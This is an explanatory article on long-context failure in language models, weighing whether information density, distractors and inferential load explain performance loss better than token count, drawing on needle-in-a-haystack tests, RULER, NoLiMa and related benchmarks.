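# Does information density, rather than token count, cause long-context failure in language models?

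## How language models read long inputs, and what counts as failure

Large language models are AI systems that take in text and generate more of it. People use them to answer questions about material too long to read quickly, such as contracts, novels, code and software logs. The models often answer worse when the input is long than when it is short, even if both inputs contain the passage that answers the question. Researchers and developers usually blame the length itself. A rival explanation attributes much of the loss to how much distinct information the text holds, how many passages resemble the answer without being it, and how many facts the model must find and combine.

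### Tokens, windows and attention

A language model processes text in tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are usually words or parts of words. A short word like "cat" may be a single token, while a long one breaks into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that 100 tokens equal about 60 to 80 English words.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, nearly everything counts toward it, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or tool results, and the answer the model is generating. In late 2026, the leading commercial models have windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million for all four of the company's current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the small Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page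 gives 1,050,000, of which the input can fill at most 922,000.

A context window of 1 million tokens can hold all of *War and Peace*, which Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) put at roughly 753,000 tokens in *You don't need long context*. Windows this large are recent. Earlier models took 8,000 tokens at a time, according to Google's *Long context*. On his weblog, the developer Simon Willison noted a window of 200,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 in December 2023 and a limited preview of 1 million for Google's Gemini 1.5 two months later. In 2025 Meta claimed 10 million for its Llama 4 Scout.

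Attention connects one part of the input with another. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers. To work out what a token means in context, the model compares it with the tokens before it, gives each of those a weight, and mixes their numbers in proportion to the weights. For a pronoun, for example, most of the weight may go to the name it refers to. The model repeats this over many layers, each working on the mixtures from the layer below, and predicts the next token from the result. The answer to a question 400,000 tokens back can influence the output only if it gets enough weight in at least one layer.

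In principle, attention can put weight on any earlier token, however distant. Some designs restrict this in part of the model. In Gemma 4 31B, for instance, some layers cover only a stretch of 1,024 tokens, while others cover the entire input. Belcak and colleagues point out that some form of attention is still the backbone of all popular language models. These models attend only backward, so a question placed after the documents doesn't affect how the model processes them.

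### What counts as failure

A model shows long-context failure when it does worse on a question with a long input than on the same question with a short one. A wrong answer about a long document is not enough to show this, because the model might have got the question wrong with only the relevant paragraph in front of it. To measure long-context failure, a tester fixes the question, supplies the text needed to answer it, and then adds more text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide to testing AI programmers, recommends running the same tasks with controlled additions, so that testers do not mistake a harder task for an effect of length. It also recommends several runs at each length, because a single run cannot separate the effect of length from ordinary variation between runs.

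The comparison works well when a few sentences contain the answer. It works less well for aggregation tasks, such as counting, where the answer depends on most items in the input. If the task is to count how many of 5,000 complaints concern billing, cutting the list changes both the answer and the amount of work. Because length and difficulty increase together in such tasks, they are hard to use as evidence for any claim about length.

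A related term is effective context length, the input length up to which a model still does a given task acceptably. It depends on the task, the standard for acceptable performance, and the model. For instance, a model may find a single fact in 128,000 tokens but have a much shorter effective length for a code change that depends on how several files fit together, an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), three Qwen3 models had to track a variable through six steps, with 30 trials at each length. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), was already less accurate at 16,000 tokens. The 14- and 32-billion versions were still correct at 28,000, the longest input tested. Such experiments test only a few lengths, so they can show which two the limit falls between but not its exact value.

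The loss matters because people now routinely give models very long inputs. A reader who asks about one scene in a novel can perhaps check the answer, but checking is harder for a code repository, where a change in one file can break another that the model overlooked. Google estimates that a million tokens hold about 50,000 lines of code, and many repositories are larger.

Long-context failure matters even more for agents, which are models that work on a task through a series of actions, such as running a command and reading the output. In the simplest arrangement, the software adds every action and result to the input for the next step, so the input grows as the work goes on. Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 this way on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, and the history reached 32,000 tokens in the median task and 200,000 in the longest. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab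 (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, expect agents on long tasks to process tens or even hundreds of millions of tokens. If an agent misses a fact at one step, later steps can go wrong. The failure also matters for an auditor, an AI system that checks a long record for errors or misconduct, because the passage it fails to use may be the only evidence of a problem.

### How length and position came to bear the blame

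Two papers did much to shape the usual account. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a paragraph of Wikipedia could answer. They gave each model a question with 10, 20 or 30 short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors, text that resembles what the question needs without supplying it. A search system had picked them as the most relevant passages that lacked the answer. The researchers moved the passage with the answer from the start of the list, through the middle, to the end.

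Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the answering passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 88.3% of the time when given only the answering passage, and 56.1% of the time when given no passages and relying on what it had learned in training. With the answering passage in the worst positions among 20 or 30 passages, it scored below 56.1%, so it would have done better without the documents. A larger window did not help either, since the standard model and its version with a 16,000-token window performed almost identically on inputs that fitted both.

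In a second test, Liu and colleagues replaced natural language with 75, 140 or 300 pairs, each made of a random code and a value, and asked models for the value paired with one code. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while several other models again did worst when the requested pair was in the middle of the input. Putting the question before the data as well as after it brought every model close to a perfect score, whereas the worst result with 300 pairs had been 45.6% without this change. The same change barely affected results on the Wikipedia questions, so the fact that models attend only to earlier tokens cannot fully explain the failures there.

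The Wikipedia experiment is less clear evidence about the effect of length than its reputation suggests. Moving the passage that contained the answer did not change the number of tokens, so the U-shaped curve shows a drop in performance at constant length. To lengthen the input, the researchers added passages that a search system had chosen for their similarity to the question. An input of 30 passages was about three times as long as one of 10, but it also held 29 distractors instead of 9, and either difference could have reduced performance.

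Position affects performance in some settings, but the U-shaped pattern depends on the model and the task. Among the Llama 2 models that Liu and colleagues tested, the smallest favoured only the end of the input. In *HELMET* (2024), which extended the analysis to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best when the answer was near the end, and on long inputs they often did better with an answer in the middle than with one at the start. A 2025 study with the same main title as Liu and colleagues' paper, *Lost in the Middle*, produced the U by training small models on a mixture of two memory tasks, but found it weaker or absent in the larger models it tested. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports no detectable difference between five positions for rules in the files that instruct coding agents, though its data could not rule out a small one.

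The second paper, *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), examined the advertised window rather than position. By 2024 developers commonly demonstrated long windows with a needle test, which hides one fact in a long unrelated text and asks for it, and most models passed. *RULER* used 13 more demanding artificial tasks. Some hid several needles, while others required the model to follow a chain of variable assignments, list the most frequent words, or answer questions with unneeded paragraphs mixed in. The team tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples per task at each length. They set the standard for acceptable performance at 85.6%, the average score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens.

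| Model | Advertised window | Effective length in RULER | Score at 4K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6% | 81.2% |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 32K | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by GradientAI | 1M | 16K | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| LWM 7B | 1M | under 4K | 82.3% | 65.0% |

All 17 models had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and ten met the standard at that length. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro met it at every length tested. The gap between advertised and effective length became the paper's best-known result, but the exact figures depend partly on the standard chosen. GPT-4 scored 93.2% at 32,000 tokens, 87.0% at 64,000 and 81.2% at 128,000. Its effective length would have been 32,000 tokens under a 90% standard and the full advertised 128,000 under an 80% standard.

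These scores are also out of date. By the end of 2025, frontier models reliably solved RULER's needle tasks at more than a million tokens, according to Zhang and colleagues. This longer effective length did not carry over to OOLONG, an aggregation task in which the answer depends on almost every line. The same models still struggled on it at far shorter lengths.

In June 2025, a commenter on the forum Hacker News coined the term "context rot" for the way output gets worse as the context grows, "especially if it grows with lots of distractions and dead ends", in a comment that Willison preserved. Later uses of the term tend to omit that qualification. Anthropic's documentation applies it to a decline in accuracy and recall "as token count grows", and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) likewise ties it to the length of the context. Some practitioners had already suspected that content mattered.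 Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, complained in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens of code, but said very large contexts might suit tasks with lots of "low value" text.

### Inputs of equal length

Two versions of RULER's needle test show that inputs with the same token count can contain very different amounts of information. In one, the padding (text that serves only to lengthen the input) is the same five short sentences, starting with "The grass is green", repeated throughout. In the other, the entire haystack consists of other needles, each pairing a different key with a different value. Both inputs can run to 256,000 tokens, but a person could describe the first in a line or two, while the second contains thousands of separate facts, nearly all in the same form as the answer. Yi 34B was almost perfect on the standard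 needle test, which hides a single needle among ordinary essays, but lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when other needles filled the haystack.

Tasks can differ in how much the question asks for, as well as in the text. When Yi had to retrieve eight needles instead of one, its score fell by about 15 points. Google similarly warns Gemini customers that a request for one piece of information may succeed about 99% of the time, but that a single request for many pieces will be less accurate, and that retrieving 100 pieces at 99% accuracy would probably take 100 requests.

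Length alone may still cause some failures. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance falls even when the model can retrieve everything relevant and the input contains no distractions. But longer inputs usually also have more distinct facts, more distractors and questions that draw on more of the text. The question is how much of the failure is due to token count and how much to these other differences, which can be large even between inputs with the same number of tokens.

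## What information density and inferential load mean

Researchers use the word "density" for several properties of an input, including how many distinct facts it holds, how many passages resemble the answer, and how much of the text is needed to answer a question. One text can be denser than another by one of these measures but not by the others, so a claim that density harms a model depends on the measure used.

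Three imaginary inputs illustrate the differences. Each has 12,000 tokens, about the length used in all the tests in *Dense Contexts Are Hard Contexts* (Dettori, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). The first is a 20-token sentence repeated 600 times, the second is an ordinary essay, and the third is a list of 600 customer records of 20 tokens each. The records are identical except for two numbers: a key that identifies the customer and a value that gives the customer's balance. Each number is picked at random from a million possibilities, and no two records share a key.

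### Four meanings of density

The simplest measure is the number of distinct tokens. The text that repeats one sentence has at most 20, or 0.17% of its length. Real documents have far more. Momento, a data infrastructure company, counted 2 distinct tokens in a synthetic benchmark document and 1,329 (13.3%) in a medical one, each about 10,000 tokens long. At the medical document's rate, the essay would have about 1,600. The records probably have fewer. If a model splits each six-digit number into two three-digit tokens, the 1,200 numbers use about 900 distinct tokens, and the fixed wording adds at most 16.

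Counting distinct facts would be more informative but harder. The records contain 600 facts, one every 20 tokens, but there is no agreed rule for where one claim in an essay ends and the next begins. Dettori and colleagues measure lexical density, the rate at which a text introduces distinct information.

Another approach is to measure how far a text could shrink without losing anything. The unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one number from a million takes about 20 bits, so each record holds about 40 bits, and all 600 hold about 24,000, or 2 bits per token. The fixed wording adds very little because it needs storing only once. The repeated sentence needs fewer than 350 bits, even if each of its 20 tokens is a random pick from a vocabulary of 100,000. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951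 that English carries about one bit per character. By that rough figure, an essay of 12,000 tokens, or around 48,000 characters, holds about 48,000 bits.

Predictable text may also be easier to remember. *DENIAHL* (2024), which tests recall in language models, notes that people recall "123456789" more easily than the same digits in the order "938412675", and predicts a similar difference in models.

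The essay is denser than the records in both distinct tokens and bits. But finding one customer's balance among the records is probably harder than finding a balance hidden in the essay, because the other 599 records have the same form as the answer. This is consistent with RULER, where Yi 34B lost about 40 points when other needles filled the haystack. The number or share of distractors is therefore a third measure of density.

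That measure depends on how closely a statement must resemble the answer to count as a distractor. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models on lists that give several successive values for the same key, such as a patient's blood pressure readings of 120, 128 and 125, and asked for the latest. The earlier readings are rivals to the answer because each was once correct. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated rivals from statements that share the answer's format but concern a different key. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, rivals caused most of the loss in accuracy. The customer records contain 599 statements in the answer's format but no rivals, so a lookup among them may be easier than one would expect from the number of distractors.

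The fourth meaning of density is the share of the text that the answer needs. *NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a task information-dense when every sentence contains something essential. Its example is a family-tree puzzle of 2 to 512 linked facts, in which misreading a single fact leads to a wrong answer. Density in this sense depends on the question as well as the text. The same 600 records are sparse when the question is about one balance and completely dense when it is about the total.

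*LongIns* (2024) mixes two of these meanings. It joins exam questions into a test of fixed length, and its "density of key information" is the number of questions that fit. A test with more questions contains more distinct text but also requires more work, so either could lower the score.

| Measure | Repeated sentence | Essay | 600 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens | at most 20 (0.17%) | perhaps 1,600 (13%) | about 900 (8%) |
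| Bits | under 350 | about 48,000 | about 24,000 |
| Passages that resemble the answer to a lookup | none | few | 599 |
| Share of the text that a lookup needs | 0.17% | about 0.17% | 0.17% |

Studies appear to disagree about whether density helps because they use the term differently. Ahmed (2026), in *Semantic Density Effect (SDE)*, measured the share of a prompt's tokens that carry meaning, adjusted for redundancy, and found that the densest prompts scored 8.4 percentage points higher on average than diluted ones. *GenericAgent* (2026) likewise treats information density as something agent designers should maximise, by making the context complete and concise. Dettori and colleagues, however, found that models retrieved less from denser texts. They kept the length the same and increased the distinct information, whereas Ahmed removed or replaced low-information words while keeping the content,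 which raises density without giving the model more facts to sort through.

### Scope, dispersion and depth

Describing a question's demands requires other measures. In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers were grouping very different tasks together because the inputs were equally long. They proposed comparing tasks by scope, the smallest amount of information a task requires, and dispersion, how hard that information is to find. Dispersion is higher when the wording obscures the information, unneeded text separates the pieces, or the information appears in fewer places.

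Goldman and colleagues used the Wikipedia entry for New York City as their example. A question about the city's population has small scope and low dispersion, because one easily found snippet answers it. Counting the syllables in the entry has large scope, because it takes the whole text, but low dispersion, because there is nothing to search for. A reader needs at least two snippets from different places to answer whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy. The question "What makes the city a prominent place on the world stage?" has both large scope and high dispersion. Goldman and colleagues deliberately gave no formula for either property. They placed existing tests on the two scales by their own judgement, and concluded that few tests combined large scope with high dispersion.

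Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, supplied the formulas. Let L be the number of tokens in the input and S the number in the passages that support the answer, which they call evidence. Then:

- Evidence scope = S / L.
- Evidence dispersion = the non-evidence tokens between the first and last evidence passages / all non-evidence tokens in the input.

Suppose a question asks which of two customers has the larger balance, and their records occupy tokens 3,000–3,019 and 9,000–9,019 of the list. The evidence is 40 tokens long, so the scope is 40 / 12,000, or 0.33%. The stretch from the start of the first record to the end of the second is 6,020 tokens, of which 5,980 are not evidence. The whole input has 11,960 non-evidence tokens, so the dispersion is 5,980 / 11,960, or 0.5. The dispersion would be 0 if the records were next to each other and 1 if they were at opposite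 ends of the list, but the scope would still be 0.33%.

Qin and colleagues' formulas measure less than Goldman and colleagues had in mind. The dispersion formula depends only on position, so two records score 0.5 whether the text around them is an essay or 598 similar records. It also uses only the outermost passages, so if answering the question required a third record halfway between the other two, the score would still be about 0.5.

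Scope changes more fundamentally, from an amount to a share. If a tester adds 108,000 tokens of padding after the list, the scope falls from 0.33% to 0.03% and the dispersion from 0.5 to 0.05, even though answering the question still takes the same 40 tokens. The tester therefore has to fix S, rather than S / L, to lengthen the input without changing what the question requires.

The third property that Qin and colleagues define is reasoning depth. They represent the route to an answer as a graph, in which each operation points to the operations that use its result. Depth is the number of operations on the longest path that ends in the answer. In their example, "Which film was released first, Bichunmoo or Musa?", the two release years can be looked up independently, so each lookup has depth one, and comparing the years brings the depth to two. The result depends on what counts as a single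 operation, which is hard to settle. When two AI models drew graphs for the 6,550 questions in Qin and colleagues' benchmark, they agreed on the depth of only 65.6% of them.

Inferential load combines these demands: how many facts a question requires, and how many dependent steps must join them. Even scope and depth together can miss a large difference in work. Consider counting the customers whose balance exceeds 500,000, and then finding every pair of customers with the same balance. Both tasks need all 600 records, so the scope is 100%. Both have depth two, if reading the balances is one step and counting or comparing them is another. Dispersion is zero for both, because Qin and colleagues merge adjacent passages and the entire list becomes a single passage. But the count involves 600 records, while the search for pairs involves 600 × 599 / 2, or 179,700, possible pairs. (Random balances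 would rarely match, so a tester would have to plant some pairs.)

| Question about the records | Scope | Dispersion | Depth | Items to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is this customer's balance? | 0.17% | 0 | 1 | 1 record |
| Which of these two balances is larger? | 0.33% | 0.5 | 2 | 2 records |
| How many balances exceed 500,000? | 100% | 0 | 2 | 600 records |
| Which customers have the same balance? | 100% | 0 | 2 | 179,700 pairs |

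The most direct method takes 179,700 comparisons, but a program could skip most of them by sorting the balances first. Zhang and colleagues classify tasks by how this kind of work grows with the input. If the list doubles to 1,200 records, a lookup still needs one record, a count needs twice as many, and the number of pairs roughly quadruples to 719,400. Zhang and colleagues' tests include one task of each type: a needle test, OOLONG, and a variant called OOLONG-Pairs. They hypothesise that performance starts to fall at shorter lengths on tasks where the work grows faster.

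In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) measure load differently, by how much information the model must pass internally from one part of the input to another. Some problems, such as working out whether any route connects two points in a network, require passing a lot of information even when the input is small.

### Changing density and load separately

Density is mostly a property of the text, while load depends on the question, so a tester can change one and leave the other alone. In the comparison of two balances, with the records at tokens 3,000 and 9,000, a tester could replace the other 598 records with copies of a single sentence. The information in the input would fall from about 24,000 bits to well under 1,000, but the question would still have a scope of 0.33%, a dispersion of 0.5 and a depth of two. If the model then did better, the change in the surrounding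 text must be the reason, either because it contains less information or because the distractors are gone. Using an essay as the replacement text would help to tell which, since an essay has plenty of information but few passages that look like records.

The tester can also keep all 600 records and change the question from a single lookup to a count. This leaves the text's distinct tokens and bits per token unchanged but raises the scope from 0.17% to 100%. Any extra errors come from the more demanding question.

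Padding the list to test the effect of length also changes its density. Adding 12,000 tokens of one repeated sentence doubles the length but barely changes the total information, so information density falls from 2 bits per token to about 1. If high density caused failure, this padding should help. More plausibly, models struggle with a large amount of distinct information, however many tokens it takes up. Experiments at a fixed length cannot separate these two explanations, because total information and density rise together.

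### Three versions of the thesis

The thesis that information density matters more than token count has a strong, a moderate and a weak version. In the strong version, extra tokens do no harm as long as the distinct information and the inferential load stay fixed. If so, a model should compare the two balances as accurately in 120,000 tokens as in 12,000 when all the added text is padding. A reliable drop in accuracy would refute the strong version for that model and task.

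One can build a model for which the strong version is true, at least for repeated text. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes one that stores what it has read in separate lookup tables for each layer and has no separate signal for a token's position. When a sentence repeats, the first layer receives the same input every time, so its tables stop changing after the first repetition. The second layer's input is then constant from the second repetition on, so its tables stop changing too, and so on up the layers. In a model with 20 layers, all the tables stop changing after at most 20 repetitions, and further copies cannot affect the model's answer.

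Most language models do take account of position, so this proof does not apply to them. None of the researchers who study ordinary models defends the strong version for every kind of task. Liu comes closest, but only for retrieval. One model with 1.5 billion parameters almost always found a code hidden in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, and Liu concludes that retrieval fails when other content competes with the evidence. The retrieval tests used one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Liu also accepts that length may harm reasoning, because blank space lowered one model's score on exam questions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* disputes the strong version with evidence from five models and four tasks.

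In the moderate version, length does some harm, but density and load explain more of the failure. If so, the numbers of facts, distractors and steps in a task should predict errors better than its token count does. Wang and Sun take this position on retrieval, calling interference from similar items "the principal factor" that limits accuracy.

In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested 16 models on aggregation tasks with up to 2,000 short items at once, such as film reviews to classify and count. Success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the number of tokens, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Each extra item adds new information and requires another judgement, so the result supports density and load together without showing which matters more.

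Whether one factor explains more than another also depends on how much each varies. If the tests range from 2 to 600 records but only from 12,000 to 13,000 tokens, the number of records would almost certainly predict failure better than length. If they range from 500 to 600 records and from 12,000 to a million tokens, length could be the better predictor. The moderate version can therefore be true of one collection of tasks and false of another.

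The weak version is that greater density and load make models perform worse at a given length. It predicts more errors on the 600 records than on a needle hidden in 12,000 tokens of a repeated sentence, and it allows for any amount of harm from length. Most researchers who discuss density hold this version. Dettori and colleagues treat lexical density as a third factor alongside length and position, and Qin and colleagues write that their three properties "complement" context length. *RELIC* (2025), which tests models on applying a few hundred grammar rules to strings of at most 50 words, attributes difficulty to a prompt's density "in addition to its length".

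Some researchers still blame length itself. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that a score for answer quality fell from about 0.55 to 0.3 once inputs passed a critical length. The paper argues that using documents at their natural length, without padding or cutting, gives stronger evidence that length is the cause. This avoids side effects from artificial padding, but naturally longer documents usually contain more facts too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of the added information.

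## What needle-in-a-haystack tests leave out

The needle test, the best-known test of long-context performance, varies input length and keeps nearly everything else as easy as possible. Developers have nevertheless cited near-perfect scores as evidence that a model can use its entire context window.

### How the test works

*KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (2024) traces the test to two early versions. Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023) hid a pass key among repetitions of a few short sentences, padding that RULER also used later. Greg Kamradt hid a sentence in real prose, and his version became the standard.

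Kamradt's haystack consists of essays by Paul Graham. According to *Nevermind* (2024), the needle is a statement that "the best thing to do in San Francisco" is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The tester inserts it into the essays, gives the model the whole text and asks, "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" The tester repeats the trial with the needle at different depths, from the start of the text to the end, and with haystacks of different lengths.

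Testers usually plot the results as a grid of length against depth, with green squares where the model found the needle and red squares where it did not. The grid shows gross failures clearly. In *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), a small model's grid was green at every depth up to about 4,256 tokens and largely red beyond that. After its developers trained it on longer texts, the grid was green almost everywhere up to nearly 34,000 tokens.

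A grid that is green from edge to edge is easy to mistake for mastery of the window, because it covers every depth and every length up to the limit. But it supports that conclusion only if the things people look for in long documents are about as easy to find as the sandwich. Hong, Troynikov and Huber, in *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from the company Chroma, blame high scores on the test for the impression that long context is "largely solved". (Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable.)

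*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on whole novels, objected that the needle is unrelated to the text around it and therefore easier to find. *Evaluating Language Model Context Windows* (2024) cited experiments in which GPT-4 scored 95–100% on needle tasks but 79.7% on extracting words and 59.0% on answering questions. Familiarity may also inflate scores, since most current models are newer than Kamradt's test and may have been trained on its needle. For this reason, *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses a freshly generated random string.

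### Questions that repeat the needle's words

Every word of Kamradt's question except "What" also appears in the needle. A model can therefore find the answer by matching words, with little need to understand either sentence.

NoLiMa (short for "No Literal Matching"), a 2025 benchmark, removes this shortcut. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The two sentences share no important words, so the model has to supply the fact that the opera house is in Dresden to recognise the needle.

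Small models do badly on NoLiMa and do much worse as the input grows. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two open models on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question-answering task.

| Model and task | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, question answering | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
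| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, question answering | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

As input length rose from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B each lost about a tenth of their score on the conventional task. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B lost over half of its score and Qwen3-4B lost 87%. The increase in length was the same on both tasks, so token count alone cannot explain why scores fell so much more on NoLiMa.

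However, NoLiMa changes two things at once. Hong and colleagues note that 72.4% of its question–needle pairs require outside knowledge, such as the location of a museum. A model may miss the needle because it doesn't know the fact or because it fails to apply that fact while reading.

To isolate the match between question and needle, Hong and colleagues wrote two questions, one about writing advice, for a haystack of Graham's essays, and one about search software, for a haystack of research papers. For each question, they wrote eight needles that answered it, some in wording much closer to the question than others. They measured closeness with embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the sentences have similar meanings. On this scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the needles ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the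 papers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight lengths and with the needle in 11 positions.

In short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the needles that matched the question least. As the input grew, performance fell faster for those needles than for the close matches. The needle's position made no notable difference. Hong and colleagues conclude that input size is the main cause of the decline, since the question and the needle stayed the same and only the amount of irrelevant text changed.

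That conclusion is premature because the irrelevant text was real prose, so a longer haystack also held more distinct information and more sentences that the model might confuse with a needle that matches the question poorly. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how many such sentences there are. They hid NoLiMa needles in book text of 10,000 to a million characters, or roughly 2,000 to 200,000 tokens. One needle mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. An easier question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals, and a harder one asks who cannot eat brandade, which the model has to know contains fish.

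The researchers also ranked every line of the text by its similarity to the question, as a search system would. For the harder questions, the search had to return about a fifth of the text to reliably include the needle, both at 10,000 characters (about 1,900 returned) and at a million (over 202,000 returned). Language models don't rank lines like this, but the results suggest that ordinary text can compete with the needle when the match is weak, and that the amount of competing text grows in proportion to length.

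Models could avoid some of the failures in Banerjee and colleagues' test without a shorter input. Claude Sonnet and Gemini models answered 9 to 19 percentage points more accurately on inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters when the prompt also asked for the numbers of the lines that supported the answer. The models could evidently find more of the needles than they reported when asked for the answer alone.

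### What the haystack contains

In the standard test, nothing else in the haystack could be mistaken for the answer. In real documents, a contract may have several deadlines and a log may have several errors. Hong and colleagues took a needle that models usually found easily and added one or four distractors to the haystack. The question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle recommended writing every week. The distractors gave a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, a high school classmate's advice, and advice from the college classmate that the writer no longer considered the best.

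A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The four distractors add only about a hundred tokens, so the added length cannot explain the drop. The drop was larger in longer haystacks, however, so length and distractors compounded each other's effects. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) has since varied the share of hard distractors while holding the length at 128,000 tokens.

Some distractors misled the models more than others. When the writing-advice sentences were placed in a haystack of research papers, the models' wrong answers most often came from the classmate's worst advice and the high-school classmate's advice. Simple word matching would not predict this, because another distractor, about advice the writer had stopped believing, contains the question's full phrase, "the best writing advice I got from my college classmate". When they failed, Claude models tended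 to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

Even among text that cannot be mistaken for the answer, some kinds reduce a model's performance more than others. Hong and colleagues cite Latent List, a test in which a model must work out the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding the program with operations that cancel each other out reduced performance more than padding it with print statements, although neither changes the answer.

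How closely the needle matched the haystack's subject had a less consistent effect. In Graham's essays, models found needles about search software more easily than needles about writing, as one would expect if out-of-place sentences stand out. In the research papers, the needle's subject made almost no difference. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that two subjects are too few for a general conclusion.

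Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each haystack at random, which kept the subject and the length but destroyed the argument. They expected this to make the needle harder to find, since a stray sentence should be more noticeable in a coherent essay, but all 18 models did better on the shuffled text. Length cannot explain the improvement, because it did not change. A simple theory of information density does not fit the result either. Shuffling leaves the individual statements intact but makes the text harder to predict, so a shuffled essay should hold slightly more bits per token than the original. If more bits per token made a text harder, the models should have done worse. Hong and colleagues suggest that coherent structure may affect how models distribute attention, but they did not test this.

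Banerjee and colleagues provide further evidence that distinct information is not enough to cause failure. They used AI to write 66,834 distinct one-sentence facts, none easily confused with the needles. They built haystacks of up to a million characters from these facts, hid two needles in each, and asked a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters. The haystacks contained thousands of separate facts and very little repetition, but the researchers say the task was easy because those facts shared few words with what the question required.

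For a more realistic case, Hong and colleagues used LongMemEval, which tests whether a chat assistant can answer questions about earlier conversations. They cleaned the data by hand and kept 306 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering improved both results but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, and it wrongly replied that the chat history did not give the dates.

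This is a large effect on a task that resembles ordinary use. But the full histories were about 375 times as long as the short versions, and they also included distractors and required the model to locate the relevant parts, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences caused the effect. The needle experiments control such factors better, but their 194,480 model calls covered only two questions. *Lost in the Evidence?* (Parapar, 2026), a study of systems that search for documents before answering, found that a small set of topics can hide or exaggerate the effects of document order. The effects of distractors and shuffling may be just as sensitive to the choice of question.

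### How long the needle is

A needle is normally a single sentence. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer needles are easier to find. For questions that people had typed into Google, they prepared three versions of the passage that answers each: the sentence with the answer, the paragraph around it, and that paragraph with four more on either side. They also lengthened the needles for biomedical questions, by adding a database query and the rows it returned, and for mathematics problems, where the shortest needle was the final answer and the longest included up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

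The researchers placed each passage at different points among about 20,000 tokens of distractors. The distractors for the Google and biomedical questions covered related subjects but did not contain the answer. Those for the mathematics problems were solutions to other problems.

With no distractors, the length of the passage made little consistent difference. On the Google questions, GPT-4o answered 70% correctly with the shortest version and 74% with the longest, while Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 86% and 80%. With distractors, all seven models did markedly worse on the shorter passages. Position also mattered more for short passages, and accuracy fell when they came late in the input. More distractor text made the problem worse, and short passages were at a greater disadvantage in biomedicine and mathematics than in general knowledge.

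The amount of distractor text was the same for each version of the passage, so the longest passages produced the longest inputs, and models did better on them. If token count alone caused failure, models would have done worse on these inputs. They would also have done worse if the cause were the total amount of distinct information, since eight extra paragraphs from Wikipedia contain plenty of it. Extra information can make a question easier if that information concerns the same subject as the answer.

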